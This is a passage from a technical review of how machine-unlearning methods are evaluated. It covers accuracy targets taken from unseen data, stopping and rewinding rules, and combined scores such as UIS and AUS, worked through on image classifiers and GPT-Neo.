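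The remaining possible explanation is that the original and retrained models were trained differently. Cotogni and colleagues list the same learning rate, batch size, number of passes and learning-rate schedule for both, so any difference must lie in something else, perhaps in how the program altered the photographs during training, but the cause remains unclear.

In the other two CIFAR-10 experiments, the retrained model had less data than the original but fitted it more completely, and it did better on the test set. Shamsian and colleagues' original model classified about 96% of its training photographs correctly, while their retrained model classified 99.9% of the photographs left in its training set correctly. Cadet and colleagues report nearly the same contrast, 96% against 100%, although they too list identical settings for both models. Shamsian and colleagues also searched over several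 learning rates and two batch sizes to find the best retrained model. Their target was only 0.12 points off, but this may be partly luck, because better training may have made up for the lost data.

The four-point error could come from the retrained model rather than the target. If removing a tenth of CIFAR-10 should lower accuracy by about half a point, a well-trained model without the unlearn set would score about 88% on both sets. The target of 88.5% would then be nearly right, and the retrained model's score would be too low. Goel and colleagues' view that any procedure using only the permitted data gives a correct solution supports this interpretation. But a researcher who takes the actual retrained model as the standard has to conclude that the target was wrong. Cotogni and colleagues' method ended at 87.3% on the unlearn set, close to the target but 2.7 points above the retrained model.

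A developer can avoid part of the problem by comparing the unlearned model's accuracy on the unlearn set with its accuracy on the test set. This check assumes only that a retrained model would do equally well on the two sets, having seen neither. Cotogni and colleagues' method passes, with 87.3% on the unlearn set and 87.8% on the test set. But a ruined model can pass too. The CIFAR-10 classifier that FISHER reduced to guessing scored between 10% and 11% on both sets. The developer therefore still needs the original model's test accuracy, at least to show how much general performance has survived.

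The error from lost data grows with the size of the unlearning request. Shamsian and colleagues also tried unlearning 200,000 random ImageNet photographs, about 16% of the training set, and still compared the result with the original test accuracy of 69.8%. If ImageNet followed the same curve as CIFAR-10, retraining without those photographs would lower test accuracy by about two points, so the target would be about two points too high.

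The proxy therefore works best when the unlearn set has many examples but is a small share of the training data. Having many examples reduces sampling error, and a small share keeps the retrained model close to the original. Five thousand ImageNet photographs meet both conditions, since they are about 0.4% of the training set. Five thousand CIFAR-10 images are a tenth of the training set, and using fewer would increase the sampling error.

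### What a match or a mismatch means

If the assumptions hold, a model must match performance on unseen data to count as unlearned in the sense of resembling a retrained model. The retrained model's accuracy on the unlearn set would be close to the target, so a model with a very different accuracy cannot resemble it. Suppose the target is 82%, the unlearn set has 5,000 photographs, and the unlearned model gets 96% of them right. The gap is about twenty standard deviations, too large for chance or a modest error in the target to explain. The same reasoning counts against a model that scores 60%, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues use it to criticise methods that deliberately push accuracy on a random unlearn set as low as possible.

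A match is stronger evidence of unlearning when the generalisation gap is larger. In Cadet and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the original model scored 100% on the unlearn set and 99% on the test set, after rounding. The retrained model scored 99% on both. Because the original model's scores differ by only about a point, it nearly passes before any unlearning. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues warn that on MNIST a method can appear to succeed by doing very little. On UTKFace, where the gap was 24 points, the original model clearly fails.

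Even with a large gap, matching accuracy is not enough to show that a model has unlearned the data, because accuracy is only an average. A retrained model that scores 82% on 5,000 photographs gets 4,100 right by applying what it learned from other photographs. An unlearned model could also get 4,100 right because it still has many of them memorized, while failing on others that a retrained model would easily get right.

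## How do researchers set the target and stop unlearning when it is reached?

To apply the unseen-data proxy, a researcher has to choose a target value and decide when the model is close enough to it. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used an early rule of this kind in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They wanted to keep language models from reciting passages of their training text, and they counted a passage as forgotten once the model did no better on it than on text it had never seen.

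### A forgetting threshold for text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Jang and colleagues trained a model to unlearn passages by gradient ascent on their tokens, with no retain set. They measured in two ways how well the model could still reproduce a passage x with tokens x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>T</sub>.

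*Memorization accuracy* (MA) is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when it receives the true text up to that point:

MA(x) = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ<sub>t = 1 … T−1</sub> [the most probable token after x<sub>1</sub> … x<sub>t−1</sub> is x<sub>t</sub>]

The square bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and as 0 otherwise.

*Extraction likelihood* (EL) also starts from a true opening, but the model then writes the rest of the passage by itself:

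EL<sub>n</sub>(x) = (1/(T − n)) × Σ<sub>t = 1 … T−n</sub> overlap<sub>n</sub>(the model's continuation of x<sub>1</sub> … x<sub>t−1</sub>, the true text x<sub>t</sub> … x<sub>T</sub>)

The overlap is the share of n-token runs in the continuation that also occur in the true text. Jang and colleagues set n to 10. Suppose the model receives the first half of a 200-token passage and writes 100 tokens, which contain 91 ten-token runs. If it copies the first 18 tokens and then departs, nine runs match and the overlap is 9/91, or about 10%. EL averages this over openings of every length, because a longer opening usually makes the rest easier to extract.

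With D′ standing for a collection of text outside the training data, a passage counts as forgotten when both of these hold:

EL<sub>n</sub>(x) ≤ average EL<sub>n</sub> over D′

MA(x) ≤ average MA over D′

Jang and colleagues tested the rule on GPT-Neo, a family of open language models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. For D′, they drew 10,000 passages of 200 tokens from the Pile's validation data, in the same mix of sources as the training data. The largest model averaged an MA of 34.0% on them, which means it correctly predicted about 68 of the 199 tokens in a typical unseen passage. Much ordinary writing is predictable, so a target of zero would have required the model to lose general knowledge of English.

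The passages to unlearn came from a public benchmark of 15,000 training passages that are fairly easy to extract. Jang and colleagues unlearned 32 passages at a time until their averages met both thresholds, and repeated this with five random draws. The table gives average results in per cent. The benchmark column is the average accuracy on nine language tasks, and the dialogue column is a score for how closely the model's replies overlap with human ones.

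| GPT-Neo parameters | EL (threshold) | MA (threshold) | Benchmarks | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 (5.0) | 77.4 → 27.4 (29.9) | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 (5.7) | 92.2 → 30.4 (33.3) | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 (5.5) | 93.4 → 31.0 (34.0) | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model lost very little, while the smallest lost most of its ability to hold a conversation. Unlearning 128 passages at once hurt models of every size, but unlearning them in four successive batches of 32 did almost no harm. EL ended far below its threshold in all three models because ascent had to continue until MA met its threshold too. The rule sets only an upper limit, so a model that has been made to unlearn too much still counts as a success.

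*Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (Lee, Rim and colleagues, 2024) reuses the rule and adds a third threshold, on the average probability the model gives to the right token. MA counts the right token only when the model ranks it first, but sampling from the model's probabilities will often produce a right token ranked second. Lee and colleagues ran unlearning on three copies of the largest GPT-Neo, stopping each at a different threshold. The copy stopped at the probability threshold produced text that overlapped least with the original passages.

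The MA threshold also depends heavily on the choice of unseen text. For the same 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, Lee and colleagues arrived at a threshold of 55.5% and Jang and colleagues at 34.0%, so a model that still predicts half the tokens in a passage correctly has forgotten it by the first threshold but not by the second. Both groups measured 93.4% on the passages to be unlearned, so the difference must come from the unseen text. Lee and colleagues attribute it to using a version of the Pile without copyrighted books, subtitles and some web pages. But that material made up only about a quarter of the Pile, so even if GPT-Neo had predicted every token in it wrongly, leaving it out would have raised the average from 34% to only about 45%. The two groups must have differed in some other way too, perhaps in how they cut passages out of documents.

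The benchmark's creators did not choose these passages at random, so neither threshold is necessarily right for them. One of Jang and colleagues' examples is a publisher's list of its offices worldwide. Given the first half, the 1.3-billion-parameter model reproduced the whole second half before unlearning and about 3% of it afterwards. The same list probably appears in many of the publisher's books, so a model retrained without one copy might still reproduce it after training on the others.

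A model that meets the thresholds may also have lost accuracy on other tasks. Lee and colleagues applied plain ascent to OPT, another family of open language models. The 2.7-billion-parameter version met all three thresholds, but its benchmark accuracy fell from 53.8% to 37.0%. With their own method, which also trains the model to keep its original predictions on other text, accuracy fell only to 52.2%. OPT also lost accuracy when it unlearned passages in batches. After ten batches of 32 passages, accuracy had fallen by more than 18 points with plain ascent and by 9.6 points with their own method.

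### Going too far, and rewinding

For someone who only wants to stop a model from reciting a passage, going below the threshold does little harm. It matters more when the purpose is to hide that the data were ever in the training set. Kurmanji and colleagues designed SCRUB, their teacher-student method, to raise the error on the unlearn set as far as possible, and in 2023 they added a procedure called rewinding for privacy requests:

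1. Build a validation set with the same make-up as the unlearn set. If the unlearn set contains only cats, the validation set should too.
2. Run SCRUB to the end, saving a checkpoint (a copy of the parameters) after every epoch, which is one pass through the data.
3. Measure the final model's error on the validation set.
4. Return to the checkpoint whose error on the unlearn set is closest to that number.

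For example, suppose the error on the unlearn set is 2%, 9%, 18%, 41% and 75% after each of five epochs, and the final model's error on the validation set is 20%. The procedure then returns the model from the third epoch. Kurmanji and colleagues reason that the final model has forgotten roughly as much as it can, so if it still classifies some validation examples correctly, it must be generalising from the retain set, as a retrained model would.

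They tested the procedure with a simple membership inference attack. The attacker trains a small classifier to tell unlearned examples from test examples using only the model's loss on each. Half the examples are of each kind, so an attacker with no information would be right 50% of the time. These were the results for a ResNet that had to unlearn 100 CIFAR-10 photographs from one category:

| Model | Attack accuracy |
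|---|---|
| Original | 65.3% |
| SCRUB, before rewinding | 78.0% |
| SCRUB, after rewinding | 58.7% |
| Retrained | 54.0% |

Before rewinding, SCRUB made the deleted photographs easier to identify than they were in the original model. Their losses went from unusually low to unusually high, which also makes them identifiable. Rewinding removed most of this signal, though the attack still did somewhat better than against the retrained model.

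Rewinding changed the result in only one of the four experiments in this comparison. When SCRUB unlearns a whole category, the final model also misclassifies the validation photographs of that category, so the target error is very high and there is no reason to rewind. When most of the category remains in the retain set, the model can still recognise new examples of it, so the target error is lower and SCRUB is more likely to overshoot it.

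Unlearning can overshoot even when the model's accuracy matches the target. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) tested Bad Teacher, a method that trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the unlearn set. They used it to remove a random tenth of TinyImageNet from Swin-T, an image classifier with about 28 million parameters. Accuracy on the unlearn set ended at 61.1%, almost exactly the original model's test accuracy of 61.0%.

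Their attack compares the probability the model gives to the right label with the average from four models trained without the unlearn set. They report how often a random unlearned photograph gets a higher score than a random unseen one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The figure was 86.4% for the original model and 28.2% after Bad Teacher. An attacker who reversed the ranking would therefore be right 71.8% of the time. After Bad Teacher, the model still ranked the right label first about as often as it should, but gave it noticeably less probability than it did on unseen photographs.

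Rewinding uses the validation error of the model at the end of the run as its target. If the run damages the whole model, that target will be too high, and the procedure may accept a ruined model, such as the ViT after plain gradient ascent. SCRUB reduces this risk by training on the retain set between its forgetting steps and again at the end.

A matched validation set can also be very small. In Kurmanji and colleagues' smaller experiments, each category had 25 validation examples. If the true error rate is 20%, an estimate from 25 examples has a standard deviation of eight percentage points, which is enough to change which checkpoint is chosen.

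### Stopping at the original model's test accuracy

Cotogni and colleagues set the target before unlearning starts, so that it doesn't come from a model that unlearning may have damaged. Their method, DUCK, has two phases. In the high-forget phase, it pulls the unlearn examples towards wrong categories while training normally on the retain set. After each epoch it checks accuracy on the unlearn set, and for random unlearning it stops once that accuracy falls below the original model's test accuracy. If that never happens, it stops after ten epochs.

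The low-forget phase then lasts two epochs. For random unlearning, DUCK cuts the weight on forgetting to 30% of its earlier value, so that the model can recover lost performance without relearning the unlearn set. There is no further check against the target, and the final accuracy can drift away from it. On average it ended slightly low:

| Dataset | Target | Final accuracy on the unlearn set |
|---|---|---|
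| CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.1% | 67.2% |

The stopping rule works this well only because the two parts of the training loss balance each other. When Cotogni and colleagues switched off the forgetting part on CIFAR-100, accuracy on the unlearn set was still 98.9% after all twelve epochs. When they switched off the retain part, unlearn-set accuracy fell to 2.9% and test accuracy to 8.8%. Checking once per epoch offers little protection against such a steep fall.

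Shamsian and colleagues adopted DUCK's rule in 2025 for their random-unlearning experiments on ImageNet, using it for both OrthoGrad and the methods they compared it to. They applied it with their 0.5-point tolerance and also counted any accuracy below the target as reaching it. If a method did not reach the target within a set number of epochs, they reported its results from the last epoch. They did this to bring all the methods to the same level of forgetting, so that they could compare them on test accuracy alone.

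The methods finished at quite different accuracies. With the ViT, the target was 81.1%. OrthoGrad finished at 81.0%, DUCK at 76.8%, and SCAR, a method related to DUCK, at 71.5%. SCRUB never reached the target and stayed at 94.5%. The rule has no lower limit, so 71.5% counts as a success, although a retrained model would probably be much closer to 81%. A tolerance on both sides of the target would catch such cases, and a developer could land closer to the target by checking the accuracy several times per epoch.

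Overshooting is less of a problem when the model is supposed to fail. In the speech experiments, where a speaker does not want to be transcribed, Shamsian and colleagues stopped once the model got 75% of the words in the unlearn set wrong, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. The error rate tends to jump late, and OrthoGrad ended with an average error rate of 96%, which suits such a speaker better than 75%.

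The more serious risk in that setting is that the model fails only on the unlearn set. A simpler version of OrthoGrad, which removed only the component along the average retain gradient, reached 97% error on the unlearn set but only 64% on new recordings of the same speakers. A stopping rule based only on the unlearn set would have missed this gap.

### Training towards predictions on unseen data

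In all these procedures, performance on unseen data decides when to stop, and something else, such as gradient ascent, does the forgetting. Mirlach and colleagues use unseen data for the forgetting as well. Their method, Reference-Guided Unlearning (ReGUn), trains the model to respond to the unlearn set as the original model responds to examples it never saw. It needs a held-out set that played no part in training, and each step works like this:

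1. Take a batch of unlearn examples and count how many belong to each category.
2. Draw held-out examples with the same counts.
3. Run the original model on the held-out examples and average its predicted probabilities into one distribution, q.
4. Adjust the model so that its predictions on the unlearn batch move towards q, while training normally on a retain batch.

The loss for the last step is

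λ<sub>u</sub> × average of KL(q ‖ p(x)) over the unlearn batch + λ<sub>r</sub> × average cross-entropy over the retain batch

where p(x) is the model's predicted distribution for example x and the two λs set the balance between forgetting and retaining. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ<sub>k</sub> q<sub>k</sub> ln(q<sub>k</sub>/p<sub>k</sub>)

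The sum runs over the categories, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

ReGUn uses the same distribution q for every image in an unlearn batch. Suppose the batch contains one cat and one dog. The original model gives the held-out cat probabilities of 0.8 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.1 for everything else, and gives the held-out dog 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Then q is the average, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and ReGUn pushes the model's predictions for both unlearn photographs towards it. A retrained model would more likely give the unlearned cat something close to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

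The difference grows with larger batches. A batch of 128 random CIFAR-10 photographs contains roughly equal numbers from each of the ten categories, so q gives each category a probability of roughly a tenth. A model that matched q exactly would give the categories almost equal probabilities on every unlearn photograph. When Mirlach and colleagues removed a tenth of the data, the unlearned model still classified 96.7% of the unlearn photographs correctly, slightly more than the retrained model did. The retain loss and the limited number of steps must therefore keep the model well short of matching q.

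The averaging also helps explain why, in random unlearning, they got similar results whether q came from the original model or a retrained one, even though the original model had seen the unlearn set. The two models often disagreed about individual held-out photographs, but only 2.6% to 11.5% of that disagreement remained in q after averaging.

The table shows the average results, in per cent, for a random tenth of the data. The attack is the one that exposed Bad Teacher, so its ideal result is 50.

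| Data and model | Unlearn set | Test set | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original ResNet-18 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 94.3 | 93.8 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ReGUn | 96.7 | 90.6 | 51.0 |
| TinyImageNet, original Swin-T | 100.0 | 61.0 | 86.4 |
| TinyImageNet, retrained | 59.5 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
| TinyImageNet, ReGUn | 63.3 | 52.7 | 49.9 |

ReGUn brought the attack close to chance on both datasets, but it reduced general performance. On TinyImageNet, its test accuracy was 6.6 points below the retrained model's. It could also overshoot. When the unlearn set was only 1% of the TinyImageNet data, its accuracy on that set fell to 52.9%, compared with 61.5% for the retrained model, and the attack score fell to 45.1%.

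The held-out set can be small. On CIFAR-10, Mirlach and colleagues started with about 4,500 held-out photographs and could use far fewer with little change in the results. On TinyImageNet, the results were fairly stable with about 90 or more photographs, even though the dataset has 200 categories. A developer who set no data aside could collect new examples later, provided they resemble the training data.

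### How the targets compare

The procedures use different proxies for a retrained model's performance on the unlearn set. Another possible proxy is the unlearned model's own test accuracy. Cotogni and colleagues use it in their evaluation score, AUS, but not in DUCK's stopping rule.

| Target | What it needs | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's test accuracy | The original model and labelled unseen data | It stays the same when general performance falls |
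| Unlearned model's own test accuracy | Labelled unseen data and a new measurement at each check | A ruined model can meet it |
| Final model's error on a matched validation set | Unseen data with the unlearn set's make-up, and saved checkpoints | It is too high if the full run damages the model |
| Average predictions on held-out data | Held-out data and the original model's probabilities | It describes a batch, not a single example |

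Jang and colleagues' thresholds work like the original model's test accuracy, because they measured them on GPT-Neo before unlearning.

For a small random unlearn set and a method that does little damage, the three accuracy or error targets should nearly agree. They move apart when the request is large. Mirlach and colleagues retrained their models after removing 1%, 10% and 50% of the training data, so their results show how far the original model's test accuracy is from the number it is meant to approximate:

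| Data removed | CIFAR-10: original model, test set | CIFAR-10: retrained model, unlearn set | TinyImageNet: original model, test set | TinyImageNet: retrained model, unlearn set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 61.2% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 61.0% | 59.5% |
| 50% | 94.2% | 90.9% | 61.2% | 48.3% |

The target is almost exact when 1% of the training data is deleted, but about 13 points too high on TinyImageNet when 50% is deleted. Using the unlearned model's own test accuracy as the target would fix this only if unlearning also removed the general knowledge the model gained from the deleted half. Most methods try to preserve that knowledge.

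The targets also differ when unlearning itself lowers general performance. In Shamsian and colleagues' experiment with substitute retain data, OrthoGrad's model met the target but had barely started to unlearn when judged by its own test accuracy. It was still 12.6 points more accurate on the unlearn set than on the test set, compared with 14.1 points before unlearning, so most of the apparent forgetting was a general loss of accuracy.

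The result was much better when the retain set came from the original training data. On ImageNet, OrthoGrad reduced the ResNet-18's gap from 9.3 points to 2.4. A developer who uses the original model's test accuracy to decide when to stop should therefore also check the remaining gap, especially if test accuracy has dropped during unlearning.

### Separate data for the target and the final score

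DUCK and OrthoGrad take their target from the same test set that later provides the final score, so the same sampling error affects both. If the test photographs happen to be slightly easy, the target is too high, so unlearning stops too early, and the final test accuracy is also too high. With 10,000 test photographs and 82% accuracy, the standard deviation of this error is about 0.4 points, so using the test set once to set a target does little harm.

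Using the test set repeatedly distorts the result more. Suppose a researcher tries twenty combinations of learning rate and stopping point and reports the one with the best test accuracy. If all twenty were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner's accuracy would look about 0.7 points higher than it is. The real effect would be smaller because all twenty models are tested on the same photographs, but it grows as the test set shrinks. Under the same assumptions, the gap with 500 test photographs would be more than three points, which could easily reverse the order of two similar methods.

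The solution is to set the target and choose the settings on validation data, then measure the final performance once on a separate test set. Jang and colleagues took their thresholds from the Pile's validation data and measured general performance on other tasks. Mirlach and colleagues split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, using 5,000 to choose settings and 4,500 to build the distribution q, which left only 40,500 to train their original model. They kept the 10,000 test photographs for the final evaluation.

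A developer who receives a finished model can no longer hold out training data, but can still split the test set at random. Using 5,000 photographs to set the target and 5,000 to compute the final score would raise the standard deviation of each accuracy from about 0.4 to 0.5 points.

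## How can one test-performance number rank unlearning methods?

Even with a target and separate data for the final score, every unlearning method has two results, its accuracy on the unlearn set and its accuracy on the test set. If one method does better on the first and another does better on the second, it is unclear which method is better. Shamsian and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the same target for every method, which leaves only test accuracy to compare.

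One random-unlearning experiment on ImageNet used 10,000 retained photographs to help make a ResNet-18 unlearn 5,000 others. The target for accuracy on the unlearn set was 69.76%, the original model's test accuracy. Plain gradient ascent reached 69.94% and OrthoGrad 69.95%. Test accuracy fell to 62.5% with gradient ascent but only to 67.6% with OrthoGrad, so OrthoGrad achieved nearly the same forgetting with a much smaller loss of test accuracy.

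Once a method has lowered accuracy on the unlearn set to the target, its test accuracy also shows how specific the forgetting was. The original model scored 79.04% on the unlearn set, 9.28 points above its test accuracy. A method that only damaged the model, lowering both accuracies equally, would reach the target with a test accuracy of about 60.5%. A method that closed the gap without any damage would keep the original test accuracy of 69.8%. Gradient ascent's test accuracy was about a fifth of the way from 60.5% to 69.8%, and OrthoGrad's was about three quarters of the way.

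### How OrthoGrad works

OrthoGrad protects each retained example in the current batch separately, in these steps:

1. Freeze the model's parameters and attach small trainable matrices to them. This technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), limits how much unlearning can change the model.
2. Draw a batch from each set. Compute the average gradient g<sub>u</sub> for the unlearn batch and a separate gradient for each of the k retained examples.
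3. Find perpendicular unit vectors q<sub>1</sub>, …, q<sub>k</sub> that span the same directions as the k retained gradients.
4. Remove those directions from the unlearn gradient: g<sub>⊥</sub> = g<sub>u</sub> − Σ<sub>i</sub> (g<sub>u</sub> · q<sub>i</sub>) q<sub>i</sub>
5. Update the trainable parameters: θ ← θ − η[αḡ<sub>r</sub> − (1 − α)g<sub>⊥</sub>], where ḡ<sub>r</sub> is the average retained gradient and α sets the balance between retaining and forgetting.
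6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the stopping rule applies, then merge the added matrices into the model.

For example, a model might have three parameters and two retained examples with gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). If the unlearn gradient is (1, −1, 3), OrthoGrad keeps only (0, 0, 3), because the retained gradients span the first two coordinates. A small step in that direction leaves both retained losses almost unchanged.

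A method that removed only the direction of the average retained gradient, (1, 0.5, 0), would keep (0.6, −1.2, 3). A step along this vector leaves the average loss unchanged, but it raises the first example's loss and lowers the second's by the same amount. GDR-GMA, the closest competitor in these experiments, works with batch averages in this way.

In practice, OrthoGrad removes most of the unlearn gradient. In random unlearning on CIFAR-10, the remaining part averaged 23% of the full gradient's length. The update also weights retaining much more than forgetting, with α set to 0.9 for random unlearning.

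Shamsian and colleagues also used the fixed target to measure what each part of OrthoGrad contributes. On CIFAR-10, all versions ended with between 81.4% and 82.5% accuracy on the unlearn set, close to the target of 82.0%. Removing only the average retained direction gave a test accuracy of 70.1%, and removing each example's direction gave 71.8%. Adding LoRA raised this to 72.0%, a gain too small to distinguish from variation between runs. Training on the retain batch as well raised it to 73.3%.

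### The ranking depends on the retain set

OrthoGrad does not always rank first. The table shows results, in per cent, for random unlearning on CIFAR-10 with either 5,000 retained photographs or all the training photographs outside the unlearn set.

| Method | Unlearn set, 5,000 retained | Test set, 5,000 retained | Unlearn set, all retained | Test set, all retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.1 | 82.0 | 96.4 | 82.0 |
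| OrthoGrad | 81.2 | 73.4 | 81.4 | 73.3 |
| SCAR | 81.4 | 78.9 | 80.1 | 79.2 |
| DUCK | 86.5 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 82.0 |

With 5,000 retained photographs, SCAR kept 5.6 points more test accuracy than OrthoGrad, and the two had almost the same accuracy on the unlearn set. With all the retained photographs, DUCK met the target and kept the original test accuracy. The extra data did not help OrthoGrad, which Shamsian and colleagues designed for small retain sets.

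*Is Retain Set All You Need in Machine Unlearning?* (Bonato, Cotogni and Sabetta, 2024) introduces SCAR. Like DUCK, SCAR pulls the model's representation of each unlearn example towards a wrong category. DUCK measures the distance to the category's centre, while SCAR also accounts for how the category's examples spread around it. To preserve general performance, SCAR trains the model to imitate the original on unrelated images.

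Bonato and colleagues' version therefore needs no retain set during unlearning, but it needs the mean and spread of each category's representations, which the developer has to save during the original training. A developer who receives only the finished model has to estimate them from whatever data is available. Shamsian and colleagues left SCAR out when they varied the size of the ImageNet retain set, because its calculations failed with 1,000 photographs and ran out of memory with 150,000 or more.

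### When a method misses the target

Test accuracy is a fair basis for comparison only if the methods actually reach the same accuracy on the unlearn set. In the ImageNet experiment with ResNet-18, many did not:

| Method | Unlearn set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.04% | 69.76% |
| SCRUB | 78.86% | 69.47% |
| SSD | 76.28% | 67.14% |
| OrthoGrad | 69.95% | 67.59% |
| Gradient ascent | 69.94% | 62.50% |
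| GDR-GMA | 67.35% | 66.98% |
| DUCK | 67.22% | 61.87% |
| SCAR | 64.41% | 61.20% |

SCRUB has the highest test accuracy of the seven methods because it barely changed the model. SSD, which shrinks the parameters that matter most to the unlearn set, also stopped well short of the target. These results don't show how much test accuracy either method would have kept if it had unlearned as much as the others.

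GDR-GMA, DUCK and SCAR continued past the target, which may have lowered their test accuracy, though they still count as successful under Shamsian and colleagues' one-sided rule. A rough correction assumes that test and unlearn accuracy fall along a straight line from the original model to the final one. GDR-GMA lost 11.69 points on the unlearn set and 2.78 on the test set. Under this assumption, it would have reached the target after losing 9.28 points on the unlearn set and 2.21 on the test set, leaving a test accuracy of 67.55%. The same correction gives OrthoGrad 67.54%, so its apparent lead over GDR-GMA could be entirely due to where the two methods stopped.

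With the ViT, the correction changes the ranking. SCAR ended at 71.5% accuracy on the unlearn set, almost ten points below the target, with a test accuracy of 77.8%. If the two accuracies were linearly related, SCAR's test accuracy at the target would have been about 79.2%, compared with OrthoGrad's 78.2%. The relationship may not be linear, so this does not establish that SCAR is better. A researcher would have to stop SCAR earlier, at the target, and measure its test accuracy.

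Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, selected language models for comparison more strictly. Before the reported runs, Kaleem set three conditions: a model could get at most 15% of the questions about the unlearned facts right, it had to keep at least 80% of the original accuracy on retained facts, and its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 20%. Kaleem excluded methods that failed any of them. In a second round, Kaleem let perplexity rise by up to 35% for some methods, disclosed the change and reported those results separately.

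Researchers can also fix general performance and compare how much each method has removed. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) do this by mixing the parameters from before and after unlearning:

(1 − α)θ<sub>before</sub> + αθ<sub>after</sub>

The mixing weight α ranges from 0 to 1. They choose the largest α that preserves a set share of the original performance on retained text. They then measure removal by extraction strength, which is higher when the model can complete the rest of a passage from a shorter opening.

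In one experiment, Llama-2-7B had to unlearn 5% of a collection about invented authors, and its extraction strength on that part was initially 0.77. Plain gradient ascent brought extraction strength close to zero on both that part and the retained text. After mixing had restored most of the performance on retained text, ascent scored 0.70 on the part to be unlearned, so it could remove very little without badly harming performance on the rest. A version that also kept the model's predictions on retained text close to the original ones scored 0.10. The methods were matched only approximately on retained text, where extraction strength ranged from 0.71 to 0.78, compared with 0.83 before unlearning.

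This approach suits language models that should lose a passage as completely as possible. When a classifier unlearns randomly chosen photographs, however, its score on the unlearn set should fall to the target but not below it, so ranking methods by the lowest score would favour those that overshoot. In principle, a researcher could still use the same mixing to bring an overshooting classifier back to its target.

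### Two scores that combine both accuracies

Because methods do miss the target, researchers also combine the two accuracies into one score. Shamsian and colleagues propose the *Unlearning Impact Score* (UIS). Write T for the original model's test accuracy, and A<sub>test</sub> and A<sub>u</sub> for the unlearned model's accuracies on the test set and the unlearn set:

UIS = ½ × (|T − A<sub>test</sub>|/T + |T − A<sub>u</sub>|/T)

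The first term is the relative change in test accuracy and the second is the relative distance from the target. Lower is better. For OrthoGrad on ImageNet with ResNet-18:

UIS = ½ × (2.17/69.76 + 0.19/69.76) ≈ 0.017

The published average over three runs is 0.016. Gradient ascent scores 0.053, and nearly all of that comes from lost test accuracy.

The *Adaptive Unlearning Score* (AUS) of Cotogni and colleagues uses accuracies written as fractions, and higher is better:

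AUS = (1 − (T − A<sub>test</sub>)) / (1 + Δ)

For random unlearning, Δ is |A<sub>test</sub> − A<sub>u</sub>|, the remaining gap between the unlearned model's own two accuracies. For class unlearning, Δ is simply the accuracy on the removed category. In their random-unlearning experiment on CIFAR-10, the original test accuracy was 88.54%, and DUCK ended at 87.81% on the test set and 87.28% on the unlearn set:

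AUS = (1 − 0.0073) / (1 + 0.0053) ≈ 0.987

The published average over ten runs is 0.986.

For class unlearning, the UIS values that Shamsian and colleagues published do not follow their printed formula. After OrthoGrad removed one ImageNet category from ResNet-18, accuracy was 0.48% on the unlearn set and 67.25% on the test set. The printed formula gives 0.515, but the table gives 0.021, which is the result if the target for unlearn accuracy is zero instead of T. Zero is the sensible target here because, with the printed formula, the original model would score 0.158, far better than any model that had lost the category.

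UIS also overstates the damage from class unlearning if the test set still includes the removed category. Shamsian and colleagues used OrthoGrad to remove three of CIFAR-10's ten categories. Test accuracy was 59.1% on all ten categories, with a UIS of 0.139, but 84.4% on the remaining seven, with a UIS of 0.014. Most of the apparent damage was the intended loss of the three categories. Cotogni and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only on the remaining categories.

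### How does doing nothing score?

Applying any such score to the original model is a useful check. In the table, the AUS values and the original model's UIS are calculated from the average accuracies in the ImageNet experiment with ResNet-18. The other UIS values are published.

| Model | UIS (lower is better) | AUS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 0.067 | 0.915 |
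| OrthoGrad | 0.016 | 0.956 |
| GDR-GMA | 0.037 | 0.969 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.053 | 0.863 |
| SSD | 0.065 | 0.892 |
| SCRUB | 0.067 | 0.912 |
| DUCK | 0.074 | 0.874 |
| SCAR | 0.100 | 0.886 |

The original model, with no unlearning applied, gets a better UIS than DUCK or SCAR and a better AUS than five of the seven methods. Shamsian and colleagues leave the original model's UIS blank, so readers would have to calculate it themselves to see how it compares.

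The original model does well because UIS adds the two errors. The score is the sum of the points of test accuracy lost and the points by which the model misses the target, divided by 2T. The original model loses nothing and misses by 9.28 points, while DUCK loses 7.89 and misses by 2.54, a total of 10.43. Keeping a point of test accuracy can therefore make up for falling a point short on forgetting. AUS divides instead of adding, but the result is nearly the same when both errors are small.

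In Cotogni and colleagues' own random-unlearning experiment on CIFAR-10, the original model has an AUS of 0.900, ahead of SCRUB's 0.854. On CIFAR-100 it beats five of the eight methods they tested. They expected the original model to score high in random unlearning, because Δ then depends on how much the model has overfitted, which is usually not very much. In class unlearning the original model scores only 0.531 on CIFAR-10, because it still recognises the category it should have forgotten.

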